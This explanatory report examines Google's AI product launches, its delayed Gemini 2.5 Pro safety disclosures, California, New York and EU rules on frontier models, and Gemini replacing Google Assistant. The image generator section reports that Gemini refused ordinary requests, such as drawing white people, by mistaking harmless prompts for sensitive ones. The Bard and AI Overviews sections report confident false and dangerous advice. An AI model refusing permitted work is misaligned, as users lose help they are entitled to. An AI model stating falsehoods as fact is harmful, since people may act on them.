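If a fault affects a share f of all inputs and testers try n of them at random, their chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A fault that affects one input in ten has a 99.5% chance of turning up in 50 tries, while one that affects an input in a million has only about a 5% chance of turning up in 50,000. So a short test should catch common faults, but finding rare ones takes a very large test or testers who guess where to look.

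The formula assumes that testers use the same mix of inputs as the public. If they never ask the kind of question that triggers the fault, f is zero for that test, and another month of the same testing will not reveal it.

### The response to ChatGPT

Google had been cautious about chatbots. In 2020 it announced one called Meena but judged it too risky to release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google let only a small number of people try LaMDA, the model later used in Bard.

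OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pichai took nine days to change the company's plans and order a set of AI products, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). He turned to Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives, to be less cautious than usual. Walker told the council to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would maintain safety standards. This account of the meeting comes from Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, who attended it and described it to her staff in a recording that the newspaper reviewed.

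By January 2023 Pichai had declared a "code red", and Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, as well as a version of its search engine with chatbot features. According to a slide presentation seen by The New York Times, Google prioritized getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation for the search demonstration. For the other products, it set a lower bar and would try to curb such problems rather than prevent them. Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms, according to an earlier New York Times report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

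Gennai herself suggested lowering the standard for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories, and some, such as child safety, still required 100%. At a December 2022 meeting, she told her group that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Her reason was the need for faster releases, so this is some of the most direct evidence of haste, but it does not show which products, if any, Google released with the lower score.

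### Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing with ChatGPT features. In a short promotional video, Bard listed discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that a parent could describe to a nine-year-old, and wrongly included the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day, according to Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

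Google responded that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was "kicking off this week" with trusted outside testers. It had therefore advertised Bard's answers before outside testing was properly under way. According to *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023), Pichai later told employees that Google had announced Bard so early because news of it could leak once outsiders had access, and Google wanted to present it in its own way first.

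Pichai's reason explains the date of the announcement, but not why nobody corrected the video. At the same meeting, an employee asked what had gone wrong. Pichai passed the question to Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, who replied that Bard had not launched yet. A reviewer with plenty of time might still have missed the mistake because the sentence sounded plausible, but a fact-check of the advertisement could have found it in minutes, without a large test. Employees called the presentation "rushed" and "botched".

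The following week, Pichai asked all employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard, Business Insider reported. His memo said that thousands of people inside and outside Google were already testing its answers, according to CMSWire. Company leaders also asked staff to rewrite Bard's wrong answers.

Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. A third wrote that its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

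In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks they had left out. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

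Both news organisations relied heavily on current and former employees, some of whom may have spoken to both. People who disagreed with a launch also have more reason to talk to reporters than those who were content with it. But Gennai confirmed in her replies that she changed the document and that the launch went ahead after her team had raised concerns. She disputes how serious her changes were and who had the authority to decide.

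Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, 43 days after announcing it. Employees had already found and reported that it stated falsehoods, so testing had not missed the problem, and more testing would mostly have produced more examples. A delay would have helped only if Google had used the time to change the product. With seven more weeks, Google could have opened Bard with PaLM 2 instead of LaMDA, though PaLM 2 could also state falsehoods.

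Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks to release Bard early, and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others wanted to release new technology quickly because they expected public feedback to improve it. Pichai also told staff that products like Bard get better as more people use them. Prakash (2023) reported that when Bard opened, Pichai warned employees that "things will go wrong".

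That argument is strongest for mistakes that users can recognise and report, and weaker for something like diving advice, where a user may not discover a mistake until after acting on it. Calling Bard an experiment did not reduce that danger much. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also had a commercial reason for the label, because they thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of an "experiment".

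Two Google employees told Bloomberg that thorough ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary at the company, except for research papers, some Cloud work and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Staff responsible for safety and ethics said they had been told not to get in the way of the generative AI tools. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

### The Gemini image generator

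Google had almost a year to learn from Bard before it added image generation to the app in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. It renamed the app Gemini a week later. Users soon found that the image generator drew women or people of colour when they asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope. NPR (2024) reported that it also often refused to draw white people.

The image generator's mistakes began with Google's attempt to avoid a problem critics had found in other companies' generators, which mostly drew white people in professional roles and drew Black people in stereotypical ones. Google wanted its feature to work for users all over the world, so it tuned the feature to show a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to belong to one ethnic group. Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google senior vice president who wrote the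 company's public explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), said the tuning failed to account for requests that clearly should not produce a range.

People often imply a person's race or sex without naming it. "Someone walking a dog" leaves both open and "a white veterinarian with a dog" states the race, but a request for a pope or a Viking relies on historical knowledge to settle how the person should look. A system that varies people's appearance whenever a request doesn't name a race or sex will do so for Vikings as well as dog walkers.

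Raghavan did not explain how Google had done the tuning. Engineers can get varied images of Vikings by fine-tuning an image model on more varied pictures, or by adding instructions to the user's request before the model receives it. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, blamed errors in fine-tuning but placed the problem in the software guardrails around the model, so his account does not settle which method Google used.

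The refusals had a different cause. Raghavan wrote that the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and had mistaken harmless requests for sensitive ones. Together the two faults looked like a deliberate policy, since the app might refuse to draw a white person but add people of other races to a scene where they did not fit. Conservative critics accused Google of bias against white people. Albergotti thought nobody at Google had meant to produce such pictures and that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong.

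Google allowed Gemini to draw people only after several internal reviews, according to a Bloomberg report described in SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024). According to the same report, Google had not tested all the ways the feature might produce unexpected results, but no company could do that, so the gap is weak evidence of carelessness.

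Google co-founder Sergey Brin said more directly that the company had "definitely messed up" and blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*). Brin had returned to work on AI at Google and had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. But his explanation doesn't settle whether haste was the cause, since testing can fall short because testers ran out of time or because they asked the wrong questions.

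Poorly chosen tests seem a more likely cause of the false historical pictures than haste. If a fifth of requests for historical people had produced a false picture, 20 such requests would have had about a 99% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.8²⁰). Testers could have tried that many in an afternoon. They might also have tried some and scored the results badly. A test that measured only how varied the people in a set of pictures were would count a varied group of Vikings as a success, and the score would improve as the fault got worse. To catch the fault, testers had to include requests for which a varied group would be wrong.

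Whether testing could have caught the refusals depends more on when the model became too cautious, which Raghavan did not say. If it happened after the last internal review, the reviewers had approved a version that behaved differently from the one released, and Google needed to test again. A crowded launch schedule makes repeat tests easier to skip.

Within about three weeks of adding the image generator, Google also renamed two products and released Gemini Ultra and the first Gemma models. Albergotti took the image generator's failure as a sign of how fast competition in generative AI had forced Google to move. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it is for Bard, where reviewers had recommended against the launch and a manager had changed their document.

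Google stopped the app from drawing people about three weeks after the feature's launch. Raghavan promised extensive testing before turning it back on, but said he couldn't promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results. On 27 February, Pichai told staff the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised changes to the company's structure, product guidelines and launch processes, along with robust evaluations and red-teaming. His memo also covered problems with Gemini's text responses, such as one that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's.

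Pichai promised better launch processes, so he probably thought the existing ones were not good enough. Google already had an AI red team, which it made public in July 2023, so having one was not enough.

This failure came from the way Google had adapted a feature for one app, not from using one model family widely. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Search and from the underlying models. Google could switch off pictures of people without interrupting its other products, and the repair did not require a new general-purpose model.

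### AI Overviews

Google took much longer over AI Overviews. It tested the feature publicly for a year as the Search Generative Experience before announcing its general release in the United States at I/O in May 2024. The conference gave Google a public deadline, but the long trial is good evidence that haste alone did not cause the failures. Google had also become more selective about when to show generated answers. 9to5Google (2024) observed that they had appeared for almost any search early in the trial but seemed less common by launch.

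About two weeks after the launch, Liz Reid, the head of Search, wrote in Google's *AI Overviews* that the company had red-teamed the feature, evaluated its answers to samples of typical queries and tried it on a proportion of live search traffic. These methods can catch different faults, but some strange answers still got through, and people shared them widely on social media.

One of the best-known answers came from the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked Google this before, and very few web pages discussed it seriously. Reid called this a data void, a subject on which the web has little good information. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about the question on its website, and AI Overviews used that page and linked to it.

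Google designed AI Overviews to show only information that top web results supported, using a version of Gemini customised for Search. This grounding works well when the results are reliable. But a ranking system only orders the available pages, so the best match can still be a bad source if the others are irrelevant. A person who opens the page may recognise a joke from its tone, but a plain summary leaves out some of those clues.

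AI Overviews also repeated sarcastic answers from discussion forums, such as advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google values these forums because they contain first-hand experience. In a smaller number of cases, AI Overviews misinterpreted the language on a page and gave information the page did not support.

Google argued that AI Overviews generally did not make things up as chatbots might, and that its mistakes usually came from misreading queries or web pages, or from a shortage of good information. Users see bad advice either way, but the cause affects how engineers can fix it. They can exclude a satirical source, for example, without changing the language model.

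The public reaction was also a poor measure of how often AI Overviews failed, because people share the strangest answers rather than the ordinary ones. Some people made nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and others faked screenshots. Some of the fakes showed dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression, which Google said AI Overviews had never given.

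Reid said Google had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries for which AI Overviews appeared. At that rate, testers would need about 21 million randomly chosen queries for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. An ordinary test would almost certainly miss such a rare fault, even if the testers were patient.

The figure measures only violations of content policies, which deal with harmful, obscene and otherwise prohibited material, and an answer can be wrong without breaking them. It also counts unique queries, so a question that a million people ask has the same weight as one that a single person asks, and the figure doesn't show what share of searches produced a violation. On accuracy, Reid said only that AI Overviews performed about as well as featured snippets, the short extracts that Search already displayed above some results. She didn't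 publish an accuracy rate for either product.

Google's sample of typical queries was also unlikely to include a question about eating rocks, because typical users did not ask it. A larger sample of the same kind would have had nearly the same weakness. The year-long trial was limited too, because its participants had chosen to try an experiment and at least part of it used the older MUM and PaLM 2 models. Reid wrote that nothing was quite like having millions of people use the feature.

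But red-teamers are supposed to ask unusual questions, and Google had reason to expect this problem. It had designed the Search Generative Experience from the start to give no answer where reliable information was scarce. The rock query was such a case, and the safeguard failed. The web had also long contained satire and sarcasm. A red team that looked for subjects covered only by joke pages could have found the fault without testing millions of queries.

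The speed of the repairs suggests the same thing. Within about two weeks of the launch, Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements. It got better at detecting nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and humour, and relied less on user-generated content where it might mislead people. It also tightened the rules for health questions and stopped showing AI Overviews for some queries where they had not proved helpful. Google could presumably have made many of these changes before the launch if its testers had found the bad answers.

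Haste may have played some part, since more time might have helped the testers think of such queries. But Google had already taken a year, and the known gaps were mainly in which questions it tested and how well an existing safeguard worked. Its repairs also left a harder problem unsolved. A filter for jokes or nonsense would miss a page that ranks well, answers a sensible question and presents false information seriously.

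## Why did Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report appear after the model?

In spring 2025, critics objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without publishing an account of its safety tests. Google called the release experimental and left safety documents for later stages. The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short summary of its design, test results and known limits, therefore came out 22 days after the model. Google's voluntary promises had set no clear deadline for such documents, but California and the European Union have since set some deadlines.

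### From the release to the technical report

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 to developers in AI Studio and to Gemini Advanced subscribers in the Gemini app, according to Kavukcuoglu's blog post announcing it, *Gemini 2.5*. Vertex AI customers had to wait some weeks. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* reports that the company opened the experimental model to all users of the Gemini app before the end of March.

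| Date in 2025 | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental release | – | 0 |
| 2 April | Google promises a report | 8 | 8 |
| 16 April | First model card | 14 | 22 |
| 9 May | Updated model card | 23 | 45 |
| June | General availability and technical report | At least 23 | At least 68 |

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that model cards and a report with more safety information were "forthcoming". A week later Google had published neither, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the release as an apparent violation of the company's promises.

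Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which followed the model's release, explains much of the delay. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next one would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. It had therefore planned its fullest report for the last stage of release, although the public could use the model from the first stage.

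In the April card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, including one "coming soon". The introduction to the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, dated 9 May, no longer included that promise. Google wrote there that it might add evaluations to its cards as it improved a model. It may have decided to publish the results elsewhere, so the edit is not evidence that it had abandoned them.

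### What Google had promised

Nolan and Kahn described three sets of voluntary promises that Google's critics pointed to. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other AI companies promised to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the best then available. Each report was to cover important limits on the model's performance, the model's effects on fairness and bias, the results of adversarial testing, and the company's safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as the company could responsibly disclose them.

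In October 2023, after a G7 meeting in Hiroshima, Google committed to a voluntary code of conduct. Under that code, developers publicly report what their advanced systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.

Google made similar promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, including to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations. The Seoul terms let a company withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The company should still share those details with its home government, which in Google's case is the US government. Google also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing its models.

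Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, told Fortune that companies unable to keep even their own voluntary commitments were clearly releasing models too quickly. He wanted lawmakers to impose requirements that companies could not avoid. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker rushed it to market before looking into its safety. In August 2025, about 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises.

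### The experimental label

Google replied that the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. But none of the terms Nolan and Kahn quoted makes an exception for experimental releases. The White House promise covered public releases of models more powerful than existing ones.

The release was plainly public, since anyone with the Gemini app could use the model within a week. It is slightly less clear whether the model was more powerful. Kavukcuoglu wrote that it led by a significant margin on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. According to Google's card, it scored 84.0% on single attempts at GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 80.2% for the best competitor listed. But it scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, where Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also beat it on short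 factual questions, by 62.5% to 52.9%.

Google could have argued from such results that no model led overall, but that would have been awkward while it was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on common benchmarks. Nolan and Kahn thought the White House promise almost certainly covered the model.

Google had a better defence on timing, because the quoted terms give no number of days. A company could publish three weeks late and still say it had published. But the delay defeated much of the purpose of the promises, even if it did not clearly break their wording. During those three weeks, people deciding whether to rely on the model had no safety report to read, and outside experts could not point out a missing test before the public began using the model.

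Google's conduct is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise about outsiders. Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute had evaluated the model, and Google did not say in its statement. Google had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini. The Seoul terms might have allowed it to withhold sensitive results, but it could have said whether a government had taken part without revealing them.

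### Late publication and late testing

There is little evidence that Google put off the safety work itself, as Wachter's comparison with cars and planes assumes. In its 2 April statement, Google said it had completed development and assurance evaluations before releasing the model. In the card, it added that it had red-teamed the model before release and that its Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. These are Google's own statements, but they are specific, and no critic quoted by Fortune offered evidence against them.

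It is less clear whether Google finished its tests for severe risks, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, before the public got the model. The 2 April statement, as Fortune quoted it, did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The card listed tests under the framework but gave no results. It also called the model "Preview" rather than "Experimental", so when Google wrote that testing took place "prior to release", it could have meant the preview rather than the release on 25 March. Google may well have finished the tests before that first release, but these two documents do not establish it.

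That gap matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the framework's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and the April card omitted this.

Late testing is worse than late reporting, because people use a model whose dangers nobody has properly examined, while late reporting leaves the public uninformed for a time. To know which happened, outsiders need to know when the company ran each test and on which checkpoint. Google's model card gives these details for the performance benchmarks, which Google ran on a version named "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25". The card gives no test dates for the safety scores and reports them only as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a reader cannot work out how often the new model broke Google's policies.

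### Other models and other companies

For Gemini 1.0, Google had published the technical report first, two months before it released Ultra. But Google was still changing Ultra during those months, so the report could not describe tests of the final version. Publishing early helps readers only if the company updates the report when it releases the model.

Fortune reported that Bankston also worried about the policy of one full report per family, because Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. A report on the base model may not describe the version people use. Google did publish a separate card for at least one variant. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, refers readers to the technical report for more detail on the wider 2.5 series.

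Google described its approach to Gemini 4 Argon's safety on the day of the model's general release, 13 days after announcing the model. Selected cyber defenders already had access by then. Whether Google was on time, and how the timing compares with the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depends on whether "release" means the first access for anyone outside Google or access for everyone.

Other companies also chose which releases needed a report, and when. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after launch. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Meta published a card for Llama 4, but safety experts criticised its lack of detail. Google's delay was therefore not unusual, and the voluntary promises gave nobody the power to overrule a company's choice.

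### California and New York

Since then, lawmakers have turned parts of these promises into legal duties.

| Rules | When they apply | Main document due at release | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | Transparency report | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Transparency report | The public |
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Safety and security model report | The EU's AI Office |

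California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter 2024 bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including Google.

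California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a model card.

The law requires less content than the White House promise did. It does not require a report on bias, for example. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can remove trade secrets and information whose release would threaten security, but must describe and justify what it removes.

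SB 53 has no separate category for experimental models or previews. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which would cover independent experts whom Google asks to test an early version. Google could argue that an experimental release also exists to collect feedback, but the argument is weak when every user of a popular app can use the model to write emails. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, which Google's April card does not show, the same release today would probably require a report on the first day.

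The definition could also make the deadline earlier for a restricted release. If the cyber defenders used Argon mainly to find software flaws rather than to evaluate the model, California's deadline was the day they got access, not the day of the general release.

Developers must also publish a report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The law leaves each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a change is substantial. Google could therefore treat a series of small updates as too minor to report. But *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the framework binds the company that writes it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. Alphabet took in about that much revenue every minute in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity may deter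 Google more than the fine.

The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. State law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

New York has copied most of this. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has nearly the same release duty and the same definition of deployment as California's law, so it treats previews and modified versions the same way.

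New York is stricter in other ways. A developer there needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, while in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. New York also bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers ownership and contact details but not test results.

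### The European Union

EU duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of these models, and Google discontinued it before the deadline.

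The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, so the Commission can know about a model well before its release.

Google has signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), a voluntary set of measures companies can use to show they comply with the law. Signatories must give a model report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, by the time they place the model on the market. They can redact only what national security law requires.

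The code allows a signatory to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, but it must immediately send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after releasing the model, so it would have missed even the extended deadline by a day. The card was also much less detailed than the report the code requires.

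Europeans outside the AI Office have a weaker claim to information. Signatories publish a summary of the report only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no separate deadline for it. A company could therefore report to the regulator on time but inform the public late. California's law fills that gap for the models it covers, because people in Europe can also read what the company publishes on its website to comply.

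The EU code also deals more directly with late testing than California's law does. California requires a developer to summarise its risk assessments at release, but largely leaves the choice and length of tests to the developer's own framework. A signatory to the EU code must judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before putting it on the market. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators, with an exception for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed.

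Calling a model experimental would probably not postpone these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, including through an API, a cloud service or an app. The law exempts models used for research or prototyping, but only until they reach the market. The Commission's reading is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

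Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for other people or affects people's rights in the EU. This would probably include a Gemini model that Google never offered to customers but needed to run part of Search, but not one that researchers used only for experiments.

The code gives more specific examples than California's law of when a modified model needs an updated report. More post-training, new tools or extra computing power for each answer can require an update if the change seriously weakens the company's case that the risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed model. A major change in how products use the model can also require an update, so Google may have to revise a report when it puts an existing Gemini model into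 a new product.

Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if they will release a more capable model within a month. Google could often use this exception if it keeps releasing models as quickly as it did in autumn 2026. The new model would still need a report, although one document can cover several closely related models.

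Businesses that adapt Gemini for their own use have fewer duties. In the Commission's interpretation, a business becomes responsible as a model provider only if its changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning takes far less.

Amendments in 2026 also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office can now examine both a Gemini model and the Google products built on it.

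During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, about two months before Google announced Argon. The Commission can now demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the Commission counted all of Alphabet's revenue, annualized from the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $15 billion.

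## Why did replacing Google Assistant on Android take longer than planned?

Google Assistant, the voice assistant Google launched in 2016, runs on phones, watches, cars, televisions and home speakers. In March 2025 Google planned to replace it with Gemini on most phones by the end of that year, but it did not start removing Assistant until 4 September 2026. The only reason Google gave was that it wanted a seamless transition. A likely reason is that Assistant was very good at small jobs such as alarms and timers, and a more capable language model is not automatically as good at them.

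### How Assistant set an alarm

Assistant matched each request to one of a set of predefined actions, which Google's guide for Android developers calls built-in intents. Each intent covers the common ways of asking for one thing, such as starting a run or sending a message. A developer lists the intents an app supports, and Google registers them when the developer uploads the app. When someone says "Hey Google, start a run on Example App", Assistant finds the matching intent, checks that it is registered for the app, extracts the details of the request and sends them to the app in a structured message.

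Android has a standard alarm message called SET_ALARM, which Google's reference page lists with separate fields for the hour, minutes, weekdays and a label. When someone says "Wake me up on weekdays at 7 AM", Assistant only has to classify it as an alarm request and fill in 7, 0 and Monday to Friday. The clock app then creates the alarm and can report which one it made, so that a later request to dismiss it reaches the right alarm.

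Assistant had so few decisions to make that it could become very reliable. In 2021 Google rebuilt its language understanding for alarms and timers using BERT, which it already used in Search. Pinsky (2021), in *Loud and clear*, wrote that Assistant could now handle these tasks "nearly 100 percent accurately", but did not say how Google had measured this. The new version could also work out which of several timers a person meant.

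The method works badly when a request does not fit a pattern. "Turn off all the lights, except for the office lights" needs a pattern that allows for an exception. Google's *Gemini for Home*, a post about the version of Gemini for speakers and smart displays, said users had very often asked for this.

### The same alarm in Gemini

A language model can carry out actions by calling tools. Its developers give it a description of each tool it may use, including the fields the tool needs. The model processes these descriptions along with the request and generates a tool call, one token at a time. Software outside the model runs the call and returns the result, and the model then generates a reply.

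For the weekday alarm, the model would have to choose the alarm function, write the hour as 7 and list five days. It doesn't need a pattern for the sentence, so it can also handle "I have to be up at seven when I'm working". It can also combine jobs. In one of Google's examples for speakers, a user asks Gemini to add the ingredients for paella to a shopping list and check off the spices on a pantry list. But the model can act only through the tools it has, so even one that solves olympiad mathematics problems can't set an alarm until engineers connect it to a clock.

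The model can also fill in the fields incorrectly. Every field of SET_ALARM is optional, so a call that leaves out the weekdays is still valid. The clock app can't detect the omission and sets an alarm that rings once instead of on all five days. If the model writes 19 instead of 7 for the hour, the alarm rings in the evening.

Gemini had similar faults on home speakers. Google (2026) reported in its Google Home release notes that it fixed recurring alarms in March 2026 and stopped Gemini from confusing AM and PM in May. The notes do not give the cause of either fault, so the faults may have come from the surrounding software rather than the model.

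Small differences in reliability matter a lot for tasks that people repeat every day. If a household gives ten commands a day, an assistant that gets 99% of them right will fail about once every ten days, and one that gets 95% right will fail about every other day. If the assistant fails to set an alarm, the user may not find out until they have overslept.

Speed is another problem. A large model takes time to generate each token, and to control a home it also needs information about the rooms and devices. CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* (2026) suggested that this complexity can slow commands down. In March 2026 Google cut the delay for the most common commands by up to 40%. In April it changed how it processed commands and home layouts, which saved up to 1.5 seconds when someone switched a light or plug. Google has also shortened Gemini's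 replies, so that "Alarm set for 9 AM" replaced a full sentence confirming the alarm.

### From an optional app to a deadline

Google released the Gemini app for Android on 8 February 2024, first in English in the United States. Users could choose to have Gemini respond instead of Assistant when they said "Hey Google" or held the power button. Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, wrote that Gemini would set timers, make calls and control smart-home devices, and that Google was working on more of Assistant's features. According to Android Authority's *Google Bard is now Gemini* (2024), Gemini had most of Assistant's features, but full parity was "a ways off".

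Thirteen months later, Google set its first deadline when Marquardt (2025), in *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini*, announced that most mobile devices would lose Assistant later that year. He wrote that millions of people had already switched and that Google had added some of the most requested features, including playing music, setting timers and taking actions from the lock screen. Hsiao had promised timers at launch, so the first version of that feature may have been incomplete.

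| Function | Device | When Google added or fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Timers, calls and smart-home control | Phones | February 2024, with timers listed again in March 2025 |
| Music and lock-screen actions | Phones | By March 2025 |
| Recurring alarms and snooze | Home speakers and displays | March 2026 |
| Follow-up requests without repeating "Hey Google" | Home speakers and displays | From April 2026 |
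| Telling AM from PM in alarms | Home speakers and displays | May 2026 |
| Turning lights back on in a follow-up, and stopping music reliably | Home speakers and displays | November 2026 |

While Gemini was catching up with Assistant, it also improved on some of Assistant's features. For example, Assistant had offered follow-up requests without "Hey Google" only in US English, whereas Gemini offered them in every language it supported on home devices.

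On 20 December 2025, Anish Kotthapalli, a community manager for the Gemini app, announced in a Google forum that the company had postponed the phone deadline (PPC Land, 2025). He gave no new date and said the work would continue into 2026. For a while, Google's help page for Android Auto, its system for using a phone through a car's screen, listed Assistant as available until March 2026, but that date also passed.

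In early August 2026 Google emailed users that it would start removing Assistant on 4 September and that the process could take several weeks. Once Google removes Assistant from a phone, the owner cannot switch back (Sharma, 2026, *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*). By 28 September the removal seemed widespread (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*). The next day Simons could no longer find the option to switch back on three phones from different manufacturers (Simons, 2026, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*).

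### Which devices still have Assistant

Google has moved phones and the devices that depend on them first.

| Device | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | Removal began on 4 September 2026 |
| Wear OS watches and headphones | Same schedule as phones |
| Cars using Android Auto from a phone | Same schedule as phones |
| Cars with Google's software built in | Assistant continued after 4 September, with no end date announced by August |
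| Televisions | Gemini was replacing Assistant on the Google TV Streamer by late 2025, but Google had set no general end date by August 2026 |
| Home speakers and displays | Gemini is optional until Google retires Assistant on 2 August 2027 |

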